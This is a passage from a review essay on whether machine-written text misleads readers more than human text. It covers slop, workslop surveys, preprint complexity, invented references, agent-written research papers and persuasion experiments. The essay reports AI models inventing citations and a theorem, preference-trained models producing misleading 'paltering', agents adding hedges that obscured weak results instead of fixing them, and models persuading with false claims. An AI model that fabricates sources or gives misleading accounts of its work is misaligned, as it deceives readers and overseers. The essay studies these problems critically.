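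Experts still need to read a written proof when it comes with a computer-checked version. In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the computer has checked only the Lean one, and mathematicians who want to rely on the written one still have to check it themselves.

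## Empty machine-written text at work and in science

Emptiness is harder to establish than a false step in a proof, which is false for every reader. An empty text may contain no errors, and a passage that tells one reader nothing may help another. Researchers must therefore decide what counts as empty before they can measure how much empty text machines produce.

The popular word for such text is "slop". In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that the word can be strictly defined, but they describe three features that most slop shares. One is superficial competence, meaning that the text looks skillfully written but lacks substance. Another is asymmetric effort, meaning that it took far less work than it would have without AI. The last is mass producibility, meaning that people can produce it in bulk for a large audience.

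Superficial competence is the only one of the three features that a reader can see in the text itself, and it is nearly the same as empty writing. The other two concern how someone made the text, which a reader usually has to guess. An empty memo that a manager had laboured over for a day wouldn't be slop.

Kommers and colleagues also defend slop, arguing that people want more specialised content than human authors can profitably supply, and that critics have been wrong about "low" culture before. In 1939 Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch, but Rockwell now has his own museum. This defence suits entertainment better than office memos, which people mostly read for information.

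The law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog define slop as AI output that takes little effort to produce, burdens the people who receive it and tends to degrade the field it enters. In *The unwritten and the unread*, Sag notes that this definition makes slop bad by definition, and asks how anyone could identify the degradation before deciding whether a given use of AI is good or bad. A researcher who wanted to count slop would have the same difficulty.

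The public uses the word "slop" more loosely. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that contained the phrase "AI slop". The largest theme, with 305 cases, was defects in the content, such as merged bodies, misspelt signs, cruelty to animals and plots that made no sense. Only 39 of these cases involved false information. In another 80 cases, users described some kind of entertainment, and most of them simply enjoyed the slop.

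Li and Banks chose forums that deal mainly with images and video, so their counts are weak evidence about text. But the study shows that "slop" covers nearly opposite things, such as a cartoon cat with human fingers, which looks wrong at once, and an empty memo, which looks fine. Figures about "slop" in general may therefore include very little empty writing.

### What copy-editors agree on

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define "slop". The respondents mentioned irrelevance (nine people), factual errors (seven), repetition (seven), incoherence (six) and low information density (five). The researchers grouped the answers under seven labels and wrote a guide to applying them.

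Five professional copy-editors tried out the guide and discussed their disagreements. Three of them then reviewed news articles, some written by people and some by models, and short answers to search queries. Each editor first said whether a text was slop, then highlighted and labelled the faulty passages. All three read the same 55 texts, so Shaib and colleagues could measure their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

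| Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The text as a whole is slop | 0.07 to 0.21, depending on the pair of editors |
| It contains factual errors | 0.75 |
| It is biased | 0.73 |
| It has too little information for its length | 0.55 |
| It is incoherent | 0.51 |
| It contains irrelevant material | 0.24 |
| Its tone is wrong | 0.24 |
| It is repetitive or formulaic | 0.15 |

Even these figures may overstate the editors' agreement. They use AC₁, a statistic that Shaib and colleagues prefer because the editors applied the labels at different rates. On kappa, a more common statistic, agreement among the three editors was at most 0.18 for each of the seven labels. For the verdict on the whole text, kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across pairs of editors.

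The editors often highlighted the same passages. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of highlighted passages overlapped with the other editor's. But they disagreed about what was wrong with those passages and whether the faults were bad enough to make the whole text slop.

All seven labels predicted a verdict of slop. Irrelevance was the strongest predictor, followed by low density and tone. But for short answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most, perhaps because an answer of about 55 words has little room for padding. All three editors marked a passage about how Roman physicians treated gladiators' facial injuries as irrelevant, a flaw that a count of false statements would probably miss.

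The editors' highlights may be biased because they gave their verdict first. Someone who had just called an article slop may have looked harder for faults to justify that verdict. The editors also had the list of faults in front of them, and without it they might have objected to other things.

Language models agreed with the editors no better than the editors agreed with one another. Given the full guide, GPT-5 called 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about a third slop. It caught only 12% of the texts that the editors had called slop. The editors' verdicts were so inconsistent that a model could hardly match them, so this low figure doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 failed.

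*Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes a different approach, based on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Its "Bullshit Index" measures a model's indifference to truth, and it sorts the results into four categories:

- empty rhetoric, which sounds good and adds nothing
- paltering, which misleads with statements that are true
- weasel words, which are too vague to pin down
- unverified claims

Only empty rhetoric and perhaps weasel words count as empty writing. Paltering is closer to a hidden flaw, because each statement holds up when checked but the reader still draws a false conclusion. In tests that included 2,400 scenarios with 100 AI assistants, preference training made these kinds of bullshit significantly more common. Asking a model to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. The preference training result suggests that such training can make text worse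 in ways raters don't penalise, and it is better evidence for this than the disputed reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. But it measures what models write, not whether readers are misled.

### "Workslop"

The best-known figures on empty writing at work come from BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* describes their online survey of 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. In the previous month, 40% had received workslop, and they spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case.

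The number of people who send workslop is less clear. BetterUp says that 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), reporting on the same survey, says that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted to sending AI content that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. The two figures probably come from different questions or cut-offs, and "at least some of the time" is a low cut-off. Later surveys gave similar results. BetterUp's *Workslop* reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month and 55% had sent it.

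*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reprints the question that respondents answered. The question covered work they "believe is AI-generated" that looked complete but was "unhelpful, low quality, and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". Respondents were therefore guessing whether AI had written it. Because of the "and/or", a useful report would count if the sender seemed to have put in too little effort.

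Collins's main objection is that the survey had no baseline. People wrote bad reports long before chatbots, and those who now send workslop might otherwise have sent something just as bad. The survey also measured the time that bad AI work wasted but not the time that good AI work saved. Collins notes that about 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop made a colleague seem more creative, capable or trustworthy, which suggests that some of them weren't reading the questions carefully.

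BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. The two figures are consistent if about 41% of employees are affected (4,100 × $186 × 12 is about $9.15 million). But the estimate counts all the time that recipients spent as a loss. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* reports an earlier tally of 1,004 responses, in which recipients spent an average of one hour and 51 minutes on each case, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If so, most of the work moved unfairly from the sender to the recipient, and the organisation lost only the 20 minutes plus whatever time the sender spent with the chatbot, which is much less than BetterUp's estimate.

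BetterUp has a commercial interest in these results. It reports that workslop is less common where employees trust their team and feel in control of AI, that a better AI tool provides neither that trust nor that sense of control, and that its own platform can help. This is a reason to want an independent survey, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The survey's most serious limitation for judging whether readers are misled is that people can report only the workslop they noticed. It would include someone who saw through an empty report and spent two hours repairing it, but miss someone who found the same report impressive and acted on it. The true amount of empty writing could therefore be higher than reported, and the machine-written amount could be lower. Managers reported receiving workslop more often than other employees (54% against 38.5%), but the survey can't show whether they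 receive more of it or are quicker to object.

### Complex prose in 2.1 million preprints

Academic readers have the same difficulty. Sag read 60 to 80 submissions to two legal roundtables in a year. Only one struck him as pure slop, though many showed what he took to be signs of AI drafting. He says low-quality papers used to be easier to spot.

Some empty papers can be recognized only by comparing them with others. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) criticizes suspected AI-written reviews of the computer science literature that repeat the same basic content, often in nearly identical words. A newcomer might learn a good deal from one of these reviews, and would need to read several to discover that the others added nothing.

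Publication records do not depend on what readers remember noticing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers posted online, usually before peer review. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which covers subjects including mathematics, physics and computer science; 676,000 from SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law; and 221,000 from bioRxiv, which covers biology.

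Authors rarely say whether a chatbot helped them, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023, when almost nobody was writing with a chatbot, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They then compared the two sets to find which words the model used more or less often than people did. If a later abstract matched the model's word use closely enough, they classed the paper as chatbot-assisted.

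After authors posted their first model-assisted paper, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had not adopted a model. Some of this increase may be an artefact, since an author entering a busy period writes more abstracts and so has more chances of being classed as a user. The researchers acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity.

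They then asked whether the writing still indicated the quality of the research. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34, and one with 25 words and 2.0 syllables scores about 12. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign so that higher numbers meant more complex writing. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. This part of the study covered about 264,000 manuscripts.

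More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of assistance, but with a lower chance among assisted papers. Assisted papers had more complex writing on average. The researchers found the same reversal when they counted only syllables per word, only certain present-participle clauses, or only promotional language.

They repeated the test on all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that publishes its referees' scores. More complex submissions again scored higher if they were unassisted and lower if they were assisted. This check is useful because it includes rejected papers and doesn't depend on how long a journal takes to publish.

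Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research. But they judge the research weak because reviewers gave these papers low scores or journals had not published them, so the language can't have hidden the weakness very well. If reviewers had still treated complex prose as a sign of merit, the most complex machine-assisted papers should have done best.

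Reviewers may still have been partly fooled. Suppose that complex prose improves every paper's chances, but that authors of weak work use it more. With invented figures for assisted papers:

| | Plain prose | Complex prose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a weak paper is accepted | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that a strong paper is accepted | 60% | 70% |
| Share of papers that are weak | 50% | 90% |
| Share of all papers accepted | 40% | 34% |

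Complex papers do worse overall here, even though complex prose raises the chances of both weak and strong papers by ten percentage points. The reversal would look the same in the records. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give reviewers the same paper in two styles.

The reversal has other possible explanations. Among assisted papers, the most complex abstracts may be those in which authors let the model do most of the writing. Careless authors probably do this more often, so carelessness rather than complexity could explain the rejections. The detector also misses authors who heavily edit a model's text, so the "assisted" group consists mostly of people who kept the model's style.

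Reviewers may also have recognised that style and marked papers down for it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* notes that experienced readers can sometimes pick up stronger signs of machine writing than automated detectors do. Reviewers who marked papers down this way would reject some sound papers along with the weak ones. The study can't count the wrongly rejected papers, because its only measure of quality is the verdicts of reviewers and editors. Those verdicts are a rough guide, since reviewers missed most of the flaws in the experiments with planted errors.

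Publication by June 2024 is an even rougher measure, since a preprint posted that spring had almost no time to appear in a journal. The results held after Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month and the field, but such data don't capture every difference between authors. For example, people who write in English as a second language seem to have gained most from the models, and their papers may be treated differently for reasons unrelated to their substance.

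The complexity score is based on long words and long sentences, so it can't distinguish a precise technical term from padding. It also doesn't measure polish. A higher score means by definition that a text is harder to read, so the study provides little evidence about fluency. It is more relevant to the question behind Oppenheimer's and Armstrong's experiments of whether difficult prose impresses people. Among these reviewers, difficult prose was associated with approval only when a person seemed to have written it.

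Assisted papers were not worse in every respect. After adopting a model, authors cited books 12% more often, and the work they cited was newer and, if anything, slightly less famous. Kusumegi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models helped authors find a wider range of literature. But models of that period also invented references, which some authors included in their papers.

### References to papers that do not exist

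An invented reference is one of the easiest false statements to check, because a reader only needs to search for the title. It is good evidence that nobody, including the author, looked up that source before publication, though it doesn't prove that the rest of the paper is empty.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, then looked for any missing ones on Google Scholar. Some real references can't be found this way because they contain misprints or no database lists them, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before chatbots. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN, and 0.27% in a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central. Assuming the trends continued to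 December, they estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

This method avoids accusing any particular author, but it assumes that ordinary failures stay constant. If authors who use chatbots cite newer and more obscure work, some of the excess may be real sources that are hard to find. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked suspicious references in computing education by hand and found that most were not invented. It confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At one 2026 conference, 2.3% of papers contained at least one invented reference.

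Zhao and colleagues found that the invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and that papers in which most references failed the search became only slightly more common. This makes the invented references harder to catch than a wholly fabricated bibliography, which a reviewer would discover with the first search. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five of them has a 10% chance of checking that one.

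Peer review removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained untraceable references with their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The comparison leaves out papers that were never published, including any that journals rejected because a reviewer noticed an invented source.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined submissions and accepted papers at language technology conferences. Papers suspected of containing invented references made up a smaller share of accepted papers than of submissions, so review filtered out some of them, but the number accepted was rising. Only about a fifth of the submissions were public, and those may not be typical.

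Estimates of how many papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, contain invented references depend heavily on the method. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that makes detection software. Its tool scanned 4,841 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them, or about 1% of the papers. Three to five reviewers had read each of the 53. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate by Russinovich and colleagues, who found at least two likely invented references in roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and a security conference.

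The higher estimate comes from automated checks, which can mistake a real but poorly indexed source for an invented one. GPTZero also had people confirm each case, which would remove such mistakes but might also discard some sources that really were invented. A company that sells detection would probably err on the high side, so its lower figure is reassuring. Even 1% is a high rate for an error that someone could have caught with a search engine.

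These counts show that reviewers seldom look up references, not that they are bad at recognising false ones. The First Proof referees, who knew the field and were checking each step, all noticed ChatGPT's invented theorem. The counts also leave out real papers cited for claims they don't support, because searching for titles can't detect these.

### Research papers by agents

In the cases so far, a person was the author, at least in name. Researchers have also asked AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, to do research and write it up.

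*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study, gave two agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and a budget of thousands of dollars. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and complained of weak experiments and unsupported conclusions.

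They also complained about the prose. One found it "dense and heavily hedged", often so much that he couldn't tell what the agent had done. The other said it was impossible to quickly separate what was important from the noise. So to experts, at least, these papers didn't even look competent.

The hedging seems to have come partly from how the agents responded to criticism. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by members of the team, says that the agents had AI tools review their drafts, and these tools raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of changing the research. Each caveat may have been accurate, but together they made it harder to see that the result was weak.

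The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually well placed to see it anyway. They also knew that an agent had written the papers, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have preferred their own approach.

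## Are readers misled more by machine-written text than by human text?

The experts who rejected the agents' papers had no human-written papers with the same faults for comparison, and most of the evidence on machine-written text has this limitation.

A fair test could use the argument that mentors reduce departures. Several people and several models would each write it up at the same length, once with the premise missing and once with sound evidence, such as a lottery deciding who got a mentor. Without knowing who wrote each text, readers would flag the ones they thought were flawed and point to the flaw. The experimenter would then calculate their sensitivity (d′) separately for human and machine texts. A lower d′ for the machine texts would mean that their flaws were harder to find, not just that readers were more willing to accept machine writing.

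Polish is harder to control for, because it may be what makes machine-written text misleading. Giving human and machine text the same polish can show whether anything else about machine writing misleads readers. Leaving the texts unedited is closer to everyday reading, but then the effect of polish can't be separated from the effects of other differences. Adding human drafts that a model has polished would help to separate them. Putting the same flaws in both kinds of text has a similar drawback to matching their polish, because it leaves out any errors that only machines tend to make.

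No published experiment seems to do all this for flaws in reasoning. The closest ones use false news.

### The same news in two versions

Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each person saw eight short items about the war between Russia and Ukraine. People wrote two true items and two false ones, and GPT-4o wrote the other four. The researchers gave the model headlines from human-written items and asked for a similar title, text elaborating on it and a picture, so the human and AI versions of a false story made much the same claim. Readers rated how real each item seemed on a four-point scale, without knowing who had written it.

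| Countries | Author | True items | False items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordering Russia or Ukraine | People | 2.54 | 2.08 | 0.46 |
| Bordering Russia or Ukraine | GPT-4o | 2.63 | 2.13 | 0.50 |
| Others | People | 2.57 | 2.14 | 0.43 |
| Others | GPT-4o | 2.64 | 2.19 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's items seemed slightly more real to readers than human-written ones, whether the items were true or false. Readers were about equally poor at separating true from false in both cases. They rated 57% of the true items and 34% of the false ones as mostly or completely real, a d′ of about 0.6.

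GPT-4o's versions had added text and generated pictures, so the small difference in belief may not come from the wording. Local experts also translated the items from English, so most people read a translator's version of the model's prose. And people probably judge a claim about a war by what they have already heard, which is a different skill from finding a gap in an argument.

Earlier studies of false news disagree. In an experiment by Spitale and colleagues (2023), 697 people judged tweets by GPT-3 and by real users. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that participants recognised false tweets slightly better when a person had written them (a score of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for GPT-3's). They may have been more willing to believe GPT-3's tweets in general, as in the European survey. Stefkovics and Gere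 also cite an American study by Bashardoust and colleagues that found the opposite, with readers rating false COVID-19 news as less accurate when a model had written it.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed all participants the same 16 stories, half of them true, with headlines written by people or by ChatGPT. These texts were suitable for comparing human and machine-written headlines, but the study was mainly about labels. Its main finding was that labeling a headline AI-generated lowered belief in it, even when the headline was true or written by a person.

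### Encyclopedia entries and short stories

Other researchers have compared human and machine texts that contain no planted falsehoods. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 people short texts on four subjects, including Canada and the US Senate. They took two of the texts from Wikipedia and two from GPT-3.5, which they had asked for entries of the same length. Readers rated the two sources about equally competent and trustworthy, but found GPT-3.5's texts clearer and a little more engaging, and read them slightly faster.

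The clearer texts did not gain more trust, which is weak evidence against the idea that easy reading makes a text more believable. However, trust was already above 4 out of 5, so it had little room to rise. The researchers had also checked GPT-3.5's texts and found no major mistakes, so the study did not test whether readers would notice them. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested an early chatbot on subjects where even that chatbot was accurate.

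In a 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University compared short stories by people and by ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026), 1,682 people each read one of six stories. Three came from literary magazines and collections, and ChatGPT wrote the other three to match them. The researchers told some readers that the author was a person and others that it was an AI, and this was sometimes false.

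The false labels separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. ChatGPT's stories scored higher for quality and engagement than the human ones. Stories labelled as human also scored higher than those labelled as AI, regardless of who wrote them. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT's stories with a human label. Other work has found the label effect many times. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a set of 16 experiments with 27,491 people that found it.

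The effect of the text is less certain because the experiment used only six stories, even though it had 1,682 readers. Three different human stories might have done better than ChatGPT's. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a study that found ChatGPT's stories less engaging than human ones, so either the models improved in two years or the choice of stories matters a great deal. LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek account of the Villanova study, suggests that ChatGPT's stories may have been easier to read, but the experiment did not test this. Enjoying a story is also quite different from being misled by it.

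### Guessing the author

Sears and Weisberg then gave other readers a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and asked which was which. In one experiment, 52% of 481 people were right, which is about what guessing would produce. In the other, only 40% of 424 were right, which would be very unlikely if they had all been guessing. They had probably noticed a difference between the stories and misinterpreted it, perhaps by assuming that the one they liked better was human. Digital Trends reports that people who were more familiar with AI systems did better.

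In two 2026 papers, the same researchers asked readers separately who wrote a news item and whether it was genuine. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments and found no reliable difference in how human the machine-written and human-written text seemed. But about 98% of the items were machine-written. If readers saw human items in proportion, there were fewer than 50 judgments of human text, and such a comparison would miss a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. The paper also reports that 1,054 participants each judged at least five items, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, not the 2,318 reported.

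In the earlier paper, *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) used 918 judgments by 154 people. They found that GPT-4's text seemed much more human than that of other models, and attributed this to a "fluency trap", in which readers take fluent text to be human. They name features such as sentence variety and grammatical errors, but say they did not extract these from the texts. Because they did not measure fluency, the paper provides no evidence that fluency misled anyone. In *Can Humans Tell?*, GPT-4's advantage had disappeared, and all six models scored close to the middle of the scale.

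Even a perfect study of this kind would not show whether readers miss errors. A reader may notice the missing premise in the argument about mentors without knowing who wrote it, or may recognise a chatbot's style and still overlook the gap. In the European survey, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling true news from false, but they too responded almost identically to human and machine items. Knowing a text's origin helps readers find errors only if it changes how they read, for example by prompting them to look up the references.

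How well people recognise machine writing also depends on what they expect. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers who sorted research abstracts into human-written, model-edited and model-written ones did no better than chance, and they called only about 10% of the abstracts entirely machine-written. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters often recognised survey answers that a model had written. Automatic checks had also flagged 80% of the participants whom the raters suspected, and the flagged answers were more polished and detailed than the rest. Readers expect that polish in an abstract, but not in an answer that someone typed for a small payment.

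### Quiz partners and champion debaters

Experiments on persuasion come closer to comparing flawed arguments from machines with similar ones from people. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a partner, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, chosen at random. Human partners earned money for being persuasive, and quiz takers earned money for being right. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

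| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so Claude helped more than human partners when it argued for the right answer and did more harm when it argued for a wrong one. If we count each refusal to follow the partner as a flag, d′, which measures how well quiz takers told wrong advice from right, is about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for human partners. The main difference was that quiz takers agreed with Claude more readily, whichever answer it defended.

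Whether this greater readiness is a problem depends on how often the partner is wrong. Based on the figures in the table, if both partners argued for the wrong answer equally often, people would do better with Claude as long as that happened less than about 38% of the time. In the experiment, Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The 38% estimate assumes that people would respond to each argument the same way if wrong ones were rarer.

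Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote about 14. Claude also used more words that express extreme certainty, such as "completely", which seemed to explain part of its advantage. A second model, DeepSeek v3, used such words even more often but was less persuasive than Claude, so these words can't explain the whole advantage.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against stronger opponents. They ran 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues, and measured how far each moved participants' views on a 100-point scale. The models moved views 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model.

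Length and speed seem to explain most of this advantage. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then had the models write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. The models' lead over debaters who had practised against an AI fell from 4.1 points to zero. At that length and speed, the models' way of writing gave them no measurable advantage over these expert debaters.

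The extra length also brought more claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of words did. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75), and false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. These are correlations, and people may have weighed the arguments or just taken a long list of them as a sign of a strong case. Confident wording doesn't explain why the models were more persuasive here, because they used fewer strongly emphatic words than the human persuaders did.

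People who change their minds about a policy have not necessarily been misled, since their new opinion may be better informed. More worryingly, people could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the same persuasive advantage could leave people better or worse informed, depending on the model.

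These results apply mainly to live conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Someone writing a report has days to assemble 37 claims, so a model has less of an advantage in a single document. The effects also faded over the next five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the models and from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect, for the human persuaders.

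### Reasons to expect a difference

One reason to think that machine-written text misleads no more than human text is that people are already easy to mislead. Medical referees missed most of the errors planted in human-written papers, and Dr Fox's audience liked his lecture even though it had little content. Detection rates may therefore have little room to fall.

The best-known reason to expect machine-written text to mislead readers more is that polish no longer takes effort, as the employers on Freelancer.com found. But people may overestimate how much polish persuades. According to Utrecht University, which is hosting a doctoral project on human and machine texts, no research has tested whether ease of reading explains why wording affects how convincing a text is.

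Readers may also learn to distrust machine arguments. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage in persuasion began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. People agreed less and less with its wrong answers, but their agreement with its right answers did not reliably fall. They became less trusting after confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers, whereas a similar experience with a human partner made no difference. These results suggest that their judgment improved, though the quiz was short and half the arguments were wrong. General suspicion seems less useful, since *Industrialized Deception* (2026), a companion to the two papers on news, reports that more suspicious readers were no more accurate.

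Machines may also make errors that readers don't expect. A person who cites a numbered theorem has usually looked it up, so a precise reference is normally a good sign, but ChatGPT gave one for the theorem it invented. It is hard to say how common such differences are. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) points out that recent research has focused on models' errors and paid little attention to people's. It studies human errors through published corrections, which leave out the errors nobody caught.

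The proofs of Euclid's propositions suggest that newer models make fewer errors, and this may matter more than any difference in how readers respond to them. Most of these comparisons used GPT-4o or older models, and the newest models in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

But people may also read much more machine-written text than they ever read human text. Suppose a manager used to receive ten reports a month, of which 10% were seriously flawed, and accepted half of the flawed ones. She was misled about once every two months. Her staff now use chatbots and send her 40 reports a month, of which 4% are seriously flawed, and she accepts 60% of the flawed ones. She is now misled about once a month, although each report is less likely to mislead her. She also receives about 38 sound reports a month instead of nine, though she may not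 have time to read them all.

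## Trials of ways to help readers find flaws

The manager who receives 40 reports a month needs to catch more of the flawed ones without doubting the sound ones. In signal detection terms, she needs more sensitivity, not just more suspicion. Researchers have tested several remedies on readers like her, but few trials used both sound and flawed texts, so it is often hard to tell whether a remedy made readers more sensitive or just more suspicious.

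### Explaining each line to oneself

Students look back from one line of a proof to the previous one less often than mathematicians do. They may reason well enough but read too passively. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, tested a remedy that takes 15 to 20 minutes. Students follow written instructions to stop after each line, identify its main idea, and explain it using earlier lines or something they already know. They should also ask why the line is there and how it connects to the rest.

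The instructions distinguish explaining from paraphrasing and from reporting that one understands, which feel similar. Their example proves that 3.14 is rational by writing it as p/q, with p = 314 and q = 100. Saying that p and q must be "positive or negative whole numbers" only paraphrases the word "integer", and saying "OK, I understand" only reports a feeling. An explanation gives a reason, for example that q can't be zero because otherwise the fraction would not exist. Someone who habitually gives such reasons would be well placed to question the division by a − b in the proof that 2 = 1.

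In the first of three experiments, 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University either had this training or read about the history of right-angled triangles. They then studied a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, commented aloud on each line, and took a test. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the others 14.2. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen trained student would outscore an untrained one about three times in four. The trained students also gave about twice as many explanations that used a definition or theorem not written in the proof (6.0 against 3.2), so they supplied more of the missing warrants.

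The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students as they read silently. The trained students again did better on the test (7.56 against 5.56 out of 10) and moved their eyes between lines more often, as mathematicians do. Their eyes also rested longer on each spot, which Hodds and colleagues take as a sign of effort. But Inglis and Alcock had found that mathematicians' eyes rest on formulae for less time than students' do, so in this respect the training may have made students read less like experts.

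The third experiment took place in an ordinary calculus course, where 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes of a lecture on either the training or a booklet about time management. The trained group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher that day, and 0.35 higher on a different proof 20 days later. These gains are less than half the size of the gain in the first experiment, but they are the best guide to what the training would do in practice. They are also large enough to be worth 15 minutes of a lecture.

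None of this shows that the training helps readers find flaws, because the tests measured how well students understood proofs that were meant to be correct. In the question that came closest, students had to say whether the product of two numbers with remainder 3 also has remainder 3, and why this stops the same method from working for primes with remainder 1. The product doesn't have remainder 3, which is why Weber's false proof about prime numbers fails. However, students were told that the method fails and only had to say why. One of the proofs, as printed in the paper's appendix, also has 4a in a line where it should have 4j. This accidental error could have been used to measure detection, but the paper doesn't mention whether any student noticed it.

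The training could plausibly improve proof validation, since a reader who looks for a warrant may discover that there isn't one. But it could also backfire, because readers told to explain every line may assume that every line has an explanation and invent one for a false step. The trained students did not give reliably fewer false explanations than the others. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the experiment with both sound and flawed proofs.

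### Training referees and slowing readers down

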